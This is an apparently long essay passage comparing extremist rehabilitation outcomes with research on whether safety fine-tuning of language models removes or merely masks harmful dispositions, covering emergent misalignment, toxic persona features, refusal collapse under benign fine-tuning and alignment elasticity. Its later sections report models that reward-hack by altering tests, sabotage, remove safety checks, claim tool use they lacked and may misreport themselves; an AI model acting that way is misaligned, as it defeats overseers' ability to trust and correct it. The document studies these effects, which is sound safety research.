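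Daily FT's *Addressing psychological needs vital* gives a more mixed picture of what people kept. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski, who helped lead the research, calls the programme relatively successful but says it has not met some of the former fighters' psychological needs. His team found that women from the Black Tigers, the movement's suicide unit, were often proud of their courage and willingness to die, but were ready to start a new life without the movement. Such a woman might appear fully changed on a questionnaire about support for violence.

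The later evidence is encouraging but limited. Wickramasinghe (2026), in *What has a little known post war rehabilitation programme for former combatants*, reports that 12,196 people completed the programme before it ended in 2021. A retired general who ran it says none has returned to militancy. Silke and Morrison, however, found that about 100 of the original 12,000 were in prison in 2015, mainly over alleged links to the Tigers. That is less than 1 percent, and the allegations don't prove that these people returned to violence. But Dayani Panagoda, a former peace official whom Wickramasinghe interviewed, says nobody has properly monitored the former detainees since 2015. The general's claim therefore rests on little more than the absence of known cases.

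Kopiga, a former Tiger in Wickramasinghe's article, now works with the police in her home town, where many of her superiors belong to the Sinhalese majority she once saw as the enemy. She credits the programme with changing her attitude. She had joined the Tigers at 16, only a few months before the war ended, and may have had less to unlearn than someone who had fought for ten years.

### What reviews of other programmes have found

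Sri Lanka's programme also contributes to the most optimistic summary of the field. Jugl, Lösel and colleagues (2021), in *Psychosocial Prevention Programs against Radicalization and Extremism*, searched about 14,000 reports and found only nine evaluations good enough to combine. On average, the programmes improved outcomes related to extremism by half a standard deviation, roughly enough to move the average participant ahead of 69 percent of non-participants. The effect on attitudes and other psychological measures alone was about the same.

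That average should be read cautiously because some of the nine programmes worked with the general public or with people thought to be at risk, who had no violent past. Only one evaluation assigned people at random. Jugl and colleagues call the results promising but say that weak study designs limit what anyone can conclude.

Two reviews published in 2025 were more cautious. One of them, *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs*, looked only at programmes for people already involved in extremism. Of 11,836 studies published up to 2019, 17 met its standards. Programmes that tried to change beliefs were harder to run and less effective on average than those that helped people disengage and rejoin society. Education, job training and social activities succeeded more often than religious instruction or online attempts to argue people out of an ideology. A check of studies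 from 2020 to 2024 found largely the same results, but the reviewers warn that the studies had serious flaws.

Their finding may partly reflect how evaluators define success. A programme that promises jobs can show that its participants found work, but one that promises to change beliefs has to show something much harder to measure. A fair test would judge both kinds of programme by the same outcomes, including how many participants had returned to violence several years later.

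Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, in *Non-Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation*, reviewed work with people aged 19 or under outside the criminal justice system. They included 29 studies, but only one could be used to assess effectiveness. In that study, at-risk young people who received individual support at home as well as group sessions were less likely to join a violent extremist group than those who had only the group sessions. The estimated reduction in the odds was 82 percent, but the data were compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 10 to 96 percent, and the reviewers judged the study to be at serious risk of bias. They concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether such programmes work, and added that the lack of evidence is no reason to think they fail.

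## What safety fine-tuning changes inside a model

Researchers can compare every weight in a language model before and after training, whereas officials have no comparable way to check whether a former prisoner still believes in violence. Since 2023, several groups have examined models' weights to find out what fine-tuning leaves unchanged. They have mostly found that models keep abilities from pretraining that they no longer show. They have less often tested whether models also keep a tendency to use those abilities.

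A language model processes text in a stack of layers. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called the internal state, and each layer adjusts these numbers. The state after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. Researchers can compare a model's layers before and after fine-tuning, or copy part of one model's internal state into another and see how the output changes.

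### A wrapper around an old ability

Fine-tuning could delete an old ability, strengthen a different one or add a small correction to the old one's output. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish these possibilities in small networks whose abilities they knew exactly. They trained the networks to count a letter in a string, almost always the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned the networks to count *b*, using strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*. A network could answer correctly by counting *a* as before and adding one.

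The networks seem to have done roughly that. They gave the right answers only when the strings kept to the pattern, so they had not learned to count *b*. Jain and colleagues called the small addition a wrapper. When they removed 5 to 15 neurons, the small units inside a layer, the networks could count *a* again and got worse at the new task. The researchers could still read the number of *a*s from the middle layers with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state.

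A second experiment used networks that write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they gave the same training to a network that had never seen a story with a twist. In one version, both networks started out writing twists at the same low rate.

| Steps of training towards twists | Stories with a twist, network that once wrote them | Stories with a twist, network that had never seen one |
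|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two networks behaved alike at the start, but the old response returned in the first sooner than it developed in the second, as one would expect from an overlay.

But the second network had to learn what a twist is and also learn to write one, so the first network's head start may have come from knowledge alone. A fairer comparison would use a network that knows about twists but has no tendency to write them. Pretraining can't easily produce such a network, because a network learns about text by learning to predict it. Jain and colleagues' definition of an ability has a similar limit, because they count a network as having an ability if a linear probe can find the right answer at some layer, whether or not the network ever gives that answer.

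The results also depended on the size of the training steps. The researchers fine-tuned with steps a tenth or a hundredth as large as the average step in pretraining. With the larger steps, the probes sometimes detected less of the old ability.

### Routing around toxic text

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied a change closer to safety training. They trained GPT-2 medium, an early language model with 24 layers, to produce less abusive text.

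They first looked for the parts of the model that produced such text. Using 561,808 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, they trained a linear probe that could tell the two apart with 94 percent accuracy. They then searched for neurons that pushed the internal state in the direction the probe had learned to recognise as toxic. The neurons in a layer together add

*m*₁**v**₁ + *m*₂**v**₂ + *m*₃**v**₃ + …

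to the internal state. Each **v** is a fixed list of numbers that makes certain tokens more probable, such as swear words. Each *m* is the strength with which that neuron fires, which depends on how well the current internal state matches a pattern stored in the neuron's weights.

Lee and colleagues trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and needs no separate reward model. DPO makes the better answer in each pair more probable and the worse less probable, while keeping the model close to its earlier version. They made 24,576 pairs of harmless and toxic continuations, then tested the trained model on 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text. An automated toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, and the quality of the writing hardly changed.

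The toxic neurons' patterns and **v**s were almost identical to those in the original model. But many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a shift in the internal state, which now matched the toxic neurons' patterns less well. If a neuron's *m* falls from 4 to 1, it adds a quarter as much to the state, even though its **v** is the same. To check that the toxic neurons still worked, the researchers altered the network directly so that these neurons fired more easily. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had started.

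The wrappers that Jain and colleagues found were small and tended to be in the later layers, while the detour in GPT-2 was spread over many layers. Lee and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from the penalty for moving away from the earlier model, which favours many small changes over one large one. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

### How later studies revised these accounts

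The toxic neurons explained only a small part of the improvement. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the study with GPT-2 and three newer models of up to eight billion weights. They set the toxic neurons in each original model to fire only as strongly as in the trained version. In Llama-3.1-8B, training had cut the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, but adjusting the 256 most toxic neurons alone cut it only to 0.488. Across the four models, these neurons accounted for between 2.5 and 24 percent of the effect.

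The rest came from slight changes in neurons throughout the network. A little over half of these neurons shifted away from promoting toxic text, while the others shifted towards it. When the researchers copied only the shifts away from toxic text into the original Llama model, its toxicity score fell to 0.278. In another model, Mistral-7B, the same step reduced toxicity more than training had.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the harmful abilities are "thinly masked" and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could bring them back. Their experiments support the first claim better than the second. The change is spread thinly over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so it might survive damage to a few of them. The researchers also measured toxicity along a single direction, but when they separated several kinds of toxicity in GPT-2, the same neuron could reduce one kind and increase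 another.

Other work has revised the idea that fine-tuning only adds something on top. Du, Li and colleagues (*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, 2025) compared pretrained models, mostly with seven to nine billion weights, with versions that had gone through later training. To find where a model stores a fact, they gave it a true statement and a false one, such as "The city of Seattle is in France." They then copied pieces of the internal state from the true case into the false one until the model's true-or-false answer changed. The pieces that changed the answer were in almost the same places before and after the later training.

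The researchers also copied internal states between the two versions. States from the pretrained model nearly always worked in the later one, but states from the later model often failed in the pretrained one, so the later training had kept the old way of representing facts and added new ones. The direction in the internal state that separates true statements from false ones was much the same in both versions. The direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones was different, and the pretrained model's direction had little effect on refusals in the later model, so the later training had largely created the mechanism for refusing.

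Researchers also disagree about which layers fine-tuning changes most. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work that found the final layers to be critical for following instructions. *Represented but misread* (2026) found a change involving weights in the early layers. The models in that study represented a text much as they had before the later training, but they used that representation differently when asked a question about the text, which affected the quality of their judgements.

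Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, also suggest that the change is in the model's final layers, at least for refusal. They studied models that refused almost every harmful request and were then trained briefly on harmless material, such as ordinary instructions. After only 100 examples, some complied with up to 85.7 percent of harmful requests, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 percent.

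The researchers then examined how far each layer leaned towards refusing or complying with a harmful request. The lean towards refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the lean towards compliance now grew earlier and ended up stronger. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) states a similar result in its title.

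These findings suggest that old harmful behaviour is not uniquely durable. Safety training also left traces that outlasted the safe behaviour it produced and made that behaviour easy to restore.

### Models as data compressors

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training might be so easy to reverse because models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards what they learned in pretraining. They treat a language model as a program for compressing data. A program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits, because a token with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. A token with probability one half takes one bit, and a token with probability one eighth takes three. The number of bits is the same quantity as the pretraining loss, apart from the base of the logarithm, so a model that learns to predict a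 dataset also learns to compress it.

A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. When it compresses a huge pretraining set and a small safety set together, compressing the pretraining set even slightly less efficiently adds many bits to the total, while compressing the safety set much less efficiently adds few. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region that gives resources to its big city before its villages.

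Their main theorem concerns what happens when someone adds a third dataset, much smaller than the other two. Let *N*₁ and *N*₂ be the sizes of the pretraining set and the safety set, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the resulting changes in the number of bits per token that each set needs. Then, up to a constant factor,

*N*₁ × Δ₁ ≈ *N*₂ × Δ₂.

The smaller set is therefore more sensitive, in proportion to the difference in size. Ji and colleagues compare the two sets to a stiff spring and a soft spring joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the soft one further.

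For example, suppose the pretraining set has one trillion tokens, the safety set has one billion and the later set has ten million. The pretraining set is then 1,000 times as large as the safety set. Suppose also that the later training makes the model slightly worse on the pretraining set, so that it needs an extra 0.0001 bits per token. If the constant factor is 1, the model then needs an extra 0.1 bits per token on the safety set.

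A 20-token passage of pretraining text takes only 0.002 more bits to encode, so the model is about 0.14 percent less likely to produce it. A refusal of the same length takes two more bits, so the model is only a quarter as likely to produce it as before. The model would seem almost unchanged in general use but would refuse much less reliably, which resembles what Guo and colleagues saw.

The theorem depends on several simplifying assumptions, including that the datasets are independent of one another and that the probabilities of different responses in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, a type of heavy-tailed curve. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption the main weakness of their theory.

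The theorem also treats the three datasets as one pool, although developers train on them one after another. If they were one pool, a safety set a thousandth the size of the pretraining set would hardly affect the model. In practice, small safety sets change behaviour a great deal, so the order of training must matter too.

The published derivation also has a sign problem. The theorem shows a rise in a score defined as a constant minus the number of bits per token. A higher score should therefore mean better compression, but the paper treats it as worse compression. The sign doesn't affect the relation between size and sensitivity, but it does affect the claim that later training makes the model worse at the safety set, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

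### Tests of resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into two effects. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original pattern of outputs. Rebound means that a model with more safety training tends to return to that pattern faster when someone trains it the opposite way.

To test whether models resist change, the researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved a copy of each model at three points during training. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. If models resist change, training them back towards an earlier state should be easier than training them forward. The loss was lower going back in all 27 comparisons, but the size of the difference varied. In one comparison the loss was 0.1666 going back and 0.2346 going forward, while in another it was 0.1719 and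 0.1721.

The effect is consistently in the same direction, but the test has a weakness because training forward and training back used different answers as training text. If the earlier copies gave simpler and more predictable answers, the loss would be lower when training back even without any pull towards pretraining.

To test rebound, Ji and colleagues trained two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 "positive" examples (either favourable film reviews or safe answers), then on between 100 and 2,000 "negative" examples of the opposite kind. The versions with the most positive training scored best at first, but their scores fell fastest and ended up lower than the others'. The fall then levelled off, which the researchers attribute to resistance as the models neared their original state.

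The formula does not clearly predict this result. In the spring analogy, more safety data should make the spring stiffer, so it should give less. A faster return would also only bring the models to the same level, not leave the most heavily trained one lowest. Perhaps the extra positive examples gave a model more practice at the task itself, such as continuing a film review, so it learned the opposite version faster. A copy with no positive training would help to test this, but the smallest positive set had 1,000 examples.

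Rebound was stronger in the larger of the Qwen models tested, which had 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more data. The researchers also found elasticity in a model with 72 billion weights. If the trend continues, it will be harder to make lasting changes to bigger models with more pretraining.

In another experiment, Ji and colleagues reversed the order, training models on unfavourable reviews first and favourable ones second. The models were elastic in this direction too. Elasticity is therefore not specific to bad behaviour, and it might help with realignment, the retraining of a model that has become misaligned.

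Later researchers have looked beyond the amount of data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual training examples. Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, point out that the theory makes volume the main influence, and they found that datasets of equal size can have quite different effects. They trained two copies of one model on the same harmful medical advice, hiding the metaphors in one version and an equal number of random tokens in the other. The copy trained with metaphors hidden gave seriously harmful answers to 28.8 percent of questions about security, compared with 47.1 percent for the copy trained with random tokens hidden.

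### Retained ability and retained disposition

Much of this evidence shows that a model keeps an ability, which is different from keeping a tendency to do harm. A model needs some representation of abusive language to recognise it in a comment or quote it in a court report. Barez and colleagues warn that information a probe finds in a model may not affect what the model does. The probe results showing the old letter count are therefore weak evidence of what the networks would do.

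Directly changing a network's weights gives better evidence, because it shows that the old parts still work. This doesn't by itself show that the old disposition remains, since a disposition is a tendency to respond to inputs in a certain way, and changing the weights is not an input. If no prompt could make GPT-2's toxic neurons fire strongly again, it would be reasonable to say that the disposition had gone, even though the neurons remained. But the trained model still scored 0.208 for toxicity on the most provocative prompts, so the disposition had weakened without disappearing.

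Guo and colleagues' experiment comes closest to showing that a disposition remained. The researchers gave their models no harmful examples, yet the models began to answer harmful requests again. The disposition may have been a general tendency to answer any question, with no special leaning towards harm. That would differ from emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad examples make a model behave badly in many other areas. However, a model that answers any question would still give dangerous instructions to people who asked for them.

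Loose definitions have made the disagreement worse. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in 2023, a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which format to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, so supporters could cite tasks that a model learns from a few examples, and critics could cite tasks that need much more training. The paper proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a result. This definition may settle what counts as superficial learning of a task, but it doesn't measure whether a model is inclined to do the task without being asked.

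It is also uncertain how far the findings apply to the most capable models. Jain and colleagues used networks that count letters or write children's stories, and GPT-2 medium has only 355 million weights. The later studies mostly used models with fewer than ten billion. None was a leading commercial model, and those go through much longer and more varied safety training. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that the problem may be worse in larger models, but their test on a model with 72 billion weights was about the tone of film reviews.

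Heavier or earlier training may change a model more deeply. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, larger training steps sometimes disturbed the old ability more, though they can also damage abilities that developers want to keep. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the text about AI in models' pretraining data. Models trained on more text about badly behaved AI systems became more likely to behave badly as AI assistants, while those trained on more text about well-behaved ones became less likely to. The difference persisted through two later stages of fine-tuning. This is better evidence of a retained disposition than a probe can provide, because the researchers measured what the models did. It also suggests that the lasting effects of pretraining could help make models safer, if developers instil good dispositions at that stage.

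## When a retrained model's earlier dispositions return

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples behaves badly in areas the examples didn't cover. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in 6 percent on 48 preregistered questions. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

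Nobody had taught the model to praise dictators, so it must have drawn on something it had learned earlier. Researchers have since tried to find out what that was, how much good training it takes to restore the model, and whether the bad behaviour can come back afterwards.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

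A lack of safety training was not enough to produce broad misalignment in an experiment by Wang and colleagues. They tested whether fine-tuning had only removed the model's safety training and exposed its underlying behaviour, using a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, this version gave misaligned answers 7 percent of the time, but only in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did. Safety training may still give some protection, because in a similar experiment that used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers instead of supplying them, models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than models with it.

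To see what the bad advice had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum,

*a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + *a*₃**d**₃ + …

Each **d** is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each *a* is how active that feature is. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features, of which only 64 could be active for any one token. This limit makes it easier to work out what each feature responds to.

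Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much more active they had become. They then added the top 1,000 to the original model's internal state, one at a time, to see which made it misbehave. In ordinary text, the feature with the strongest effect, which they called the toxic persona, was active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as airmen laughing about their wartime attacks. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

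The same feature may explain why training a model on bad car advice would lead it to suggest robbing a bank. When the researchers added the feature to the original model without fine-tuning, the model's loss fell on every set of wrong advice. Fine-tuning can therefore lower the loss by making an existing villain persona more active, and that persona also gives bad advice on many subjects other than cars.

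Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17 to 35 percent of the models' answers misaligned. Adding a single feature to a well-behaved version of the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, raised the rate to 62 percent. Adding or subtracting other features lowered the rate to about 1 percent in some misaligned models. Randomly chosen features almost never caused coherent misbehaviour.

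Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had generated from the same content did. Apparently a model can be trained on a good deal of text about villains without answering as a villain would, which fits the distinction between knowing a doctrine and being disposed to act on it.

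### How little good training restored the model

Wang and colleagues next tried to repair the GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They trained one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault. After 35 training steps, the misalignment score was 0.1 percent for the copy trained on secure code, because of a single ambiguous answer, and 0.5 percent for the copy trained on health advice. The paper variously gives the number of good examples needed as 120, 200 and "a few hundred", all small fractions of the 6,000 insecure ones.

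The repair was less complete inside the model. In the copy retrained on health advice, the toxic persona's activity fell but stayed above its original level. This copy was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to their starting level after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in the original field may reverse the damage more effectively, while training in another field mainly stops it from spreading.

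A model can have an active toxic persona feature without misbehaving, and the original GPT-4o also had this feature. But in another experiment, the toxic persona became more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, while the main test still showed no misalignment. Misalignment appeared when the researchers raised that share. A repaired model with an unusually active toxic persona might therefore be closer to misbehaving than it looks. Wang and colleagues did not directly test whether anything had survived the repair, which would have meant retraining the repaired models on bad examples to see whether they went wrong sooner than the original had.

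The repair may also have been quick because it returned GPT-4o to an earlier disposition. The model had been a well-behaved assistant long before it was trained on insecure code, and a small amount of unrelated good advice was enough to bring that behaviour back. This suggests that the bad training had probably suppressed the good behaviour without replacing it, which fits the finding by Ji and colleagues that elasticity works in both directions.

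### Repeating the cycle

In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a Chinese model with 14 billion weights, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They also ran the cycle in the opposite order. At regular intervals they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model score the answers.

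Misalignment dropped sharply after just 40 safe examples, and a second round of training on risky advice did not at first bring it back. The researchers then noticed that their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round made the model misaligned again.

After this correction, the model's apparent immunity to a second round of bad training disappeared, but the caption to the corrected graph still describes realignment soon after the change. These results support a narrower claim than the abstract's, which is that rapid realignment largely disappeared. Nadaf reads the paper the same way, and adds that the difference in length was in safe answers that Rao and colleagues had generated themselves. The paper therefore does not show that the quick repair in Wang and colleagues' experiment was an illusion, although that experiment should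 be repeated with answers of matched length.

The corrected experiment still shows that a repaired model can go wrong again, but it does not show that the old misbehaviour had been stored. The same advice could also misalign the original model, so the repaired model may be no more vulnerable than the original. Rao and colleagues do not say whether the second round took fewer examples than the first.

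### A persona that was there before the bad training

Wang and colleagues identified the toxic persona by studying models that were already misaligned. In another paper from July 2026, Nadaf looked for something similar in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in the model's internal state came from the description of the speaker.

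Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated fields and found that the differences lay in similar directions each time. The overlap between fields was 0.513 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.0008 for random directions. Nadaf calls the shared directions a persona subspace and tested the effect of removing or adding them.

| What Nadaf did | Misaligned answers |
|---|---:|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
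| Same, removing the persona directions throughout training | 0.0% |
| Same, removing random directions instead | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

The result is strong evidence that this structure helps cause emergent misalignment in this model. It is weaker evidence about how to prevent the misalignment, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give. Nadaf could not tell whether the procedure removed a tendency to misbehave or the ability to represent any bad character. The experiments started from a version of the model that had already been trained to follow instructions, so the structure may have come from that training.

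Once the misalignment had formed, it was harder to remove. Blocking the persona directions while a misaligned model was answering removed only about 36 percent of the misbehaviour. Nadaf then tried three ways of editing the weights, and none worked. After one edit, steering the model along the persona directions brought the misbehaviour back at the same steering strength as in the unedited model. If the edit had removed the disposition, stronger steering should have been needed. This is close to a test that would distinguish an overlay from a replacement, although it alters the model's internal state directly instead of giving the model new text or training.

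In a further test, a prompt that invited bad behaviour made the edited model favour misaligned answers again. Nadaf tested only one strength and measured the probability the model assigned to prepared answers, not the answers it would generate itself. All three edits also targeted weights that overlapped little with those fine-tuning had mainly changed, so a better-targeted edit might succeed.

Nadaf quotes several striking results from other researchers. Dubiński and colleagues found that common remedies can hide misalignment until a particular context triggers it. When Drake and Eberstadt tried to push a smaller model away from the bad persona during training, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 24 to 51 percent. Schreiber and Goldstein reported that emergent misalignment largely does not appear in models with public weights, but Vetter and colleagues found it in all four that they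 tested, so the choice of data and training method probably matters a great deal.

### Switching personas or damaging them

In these accounts, harmful training shifts a model towards a villainous character it had already learned. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that such training also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. If they are right, some misbehaviour may come from this damage rather than from the return of an older character.

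Researchers asked models to answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each model answered 30 questions on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times in each role. The researchers compared four model families, each in its original form, after training on insecure code, and after training on secure code.

The insecure models gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19 percent of its answers before fine-tuning, 48 percent after fine-tuning on secure code and 73 percent after fine-tuning on insecure code. Answers to the same question in the same role also became less consistent. The researchers' measure of consistency fell by an average of 75 percent after insecure code, but it also fell by 60 percent after secure code, so much of the instability came from fine-tuning in general.

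The models' scores on a test of general knowledge showed no clear loss, so they had not simply become less capable. Most of the insecure models, answering as themselves, gave high ratings to nearly everything, unlike the original models playing a toxic character, which gave low ratings to caring and fairness. Inside one of the Qwen models, the differences between characters were spread over fewer directions after training on insecure code, mainly in the final layers.

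Costa and Vicente say that switching and damage can happen together, so their account does not rule out the toxic persona. Realigning their models might have helped to tell the two apart, but they did not do this. The quick recovery of GPT-4o in OpenAI's experiment is easier to explain if the model had switched characters, since damage would probably take longer to repair. But that experiment tested for malicious answers, and a model could stop giving those while its characters remained muddled.

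### Return without hostile intent

Safe behaviour can also break down without bad examples. Guo and colleagues found this in models they trained briefly on harmless material. The damage was comparable whether they chose examples that conflicted little with safety training or picked them at random, which counts against the explanation that a few unusual examples in harmless data cause the breakdown. Starting the model's answer with a fixed phrase typical of a refusal could halve the rate of harmful answers without changing the weights, which is further evidence that the ability to refuse had survived.

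Wang and colleagues found that harmless training strengthened an existing fault in a model. Their version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes recommended suicide in response to ordinary personal problems. Fine-tuning it on harmless human-written text raised its misalignment score to up to three times the original level, mostly because it gave more answers of the same kinds. By contrast, fine-tuning it on bad advice made it misbehave in many new areas. Behaviours that researchers deliberately train into a model can also survive later safety training.

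A model's misalignment score can rise without an old disposition returning. When Wang and colleagues trained the ordinary GPT-4o on human-written text, many of its answers became garbled, and its misalignment score rose too. In one answer marked as misaligned, the model advised someone with a trespassing neighbour to ask politely, put up a sign and then urinate on the lawn every morning to assert dominance. When the researchers counted only models whose answers were mostly coherent, misalignment was below 1 percent for every set of human-written text.

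Incoherence can also make a model look safer than it is, because many tests do not count a garbled answer as misaligned. When Nadaf added the persona directions above the highest usable strength, the measured misalignment rate fell, but 87 percent of the answers that still made sense were misaligned. In Costa and Vicente's study, only 140 of 240 answers from one insecure model could be scored for alignment. A low misalignment rate after retraining is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many answers made sense.

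### Good behaviour in chat but not at work

A model can also behave well in the setting where it received safety training and badly elsewhere. Anthropic researchers found this in a 2025 study of reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is marked, for example by altering the tests meant to check its code. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks that Anthropic used in real training, and its misbehaviour spread to sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. Safety training on ordinary chats then made it behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and takes a series of actions.

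This resembles renewal, in which a rat's extinguished fear returns when the rat leaves the room where the extinction took place. The model learned to misbehave while programming, was corrected in conversation, and misbehaved again in tasks closer to programming. But in renewal, the rat stops showing fear in one room before the fear returns in another. The model's misbehaviour in agentic tasks may never have stopped, because the safety training may not have changed how it behaved there.

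OpenAI's experiments point to the same weakness in testing. Wang and colleagues examined two models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and both scored zero on the main misalignment test. Yet compared with similar models that had not learned to cheat, they were more likely to pretend they had used a tool they did not have, or to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. In the model based on GPT-4o, the toxic persona was also more active than in its non-cheating counterpart.

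### Emotional conversations and stress

A model's behaviour can also change within a single conversation. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues identified a direction in a model's internal state that tracks how strongly it is acting as its usual helpful assistant. They found that models often drifted from this role when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked the models to reflect on their own nature. Some then gave harmful or bizarre answers. Keeping the internal state within a fixed range along this direction made the models more stable. The researchers concluded that later training ties a model only loosely to its role as an assistant.

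Of these findings, persona drift most resembles a person relapsing under stress, but mainly because both situations involve distress. In persona drift, the user is distressed, and the distress reaches the model as text. Stress hormones affect a person's memory whatever the stressful event was about. The equivalent in a model would be a condition that weakened its safety training whatever the conversation was about, and none of these studies tested for that. Persona drift is easier to compare with a change of surroundings, because the conversation contains new cues while the weights stay the same.

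Harmless fine-tuning is even less like stress. It changes the weights permanently, so it is closer to new learning that interferes with old learning.

### What realigned models report about themselves

If retraining leaves some of a model's earlier dispositions in place, it would be useful for the model to be able to report them. In February 2026, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff tested whether models can do this, using three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*). They trained some copies on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then retrained the first group on correct answers to the same questions and the second on secure code for the same tasks.

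At each stage, they measured how harmful the model's answers were, how often it chose the harmful option in imagined situations, and how harmful it rated itself. All three scores ran from 0 to 1, and the original models scored close to 0. The table shows the average scores across the three model sizes after each kind of training.

| Measure | After wrong trivia | After correct trivia | After insecure code | After secure code |
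|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Choice of harmful options | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Harmfulness in self-rating | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The self-ratings rose with misalignment and fell with realignment. Across 15 versions of the models, the ratings correlated with the harmfulness of the answers at 0.79. A developer who asked these models about themselves would have learned something useful about what training had done.

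But after realignment on trivia, the models rated themselves as much less harmful than their answers were. The full-sized model had largely recovered, with a harmfulness score of 0.18, so most of the gap came from the two smaller versions. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because the researchers asked each provocative question ten times and counted only the worst answer, while a self-rating is closer to an average. Even so, the smaller models' self-ratings could have led a developer to overestimate how far the repair had gone.

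Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have rated themselves without examining themselves, because fine-tuning that makes a model produce harmful answers may also make it produce harmful descriptions of itself. They also warn that a model capable of strategic deception might misreport what it is like.

### The comparison with offender treatment

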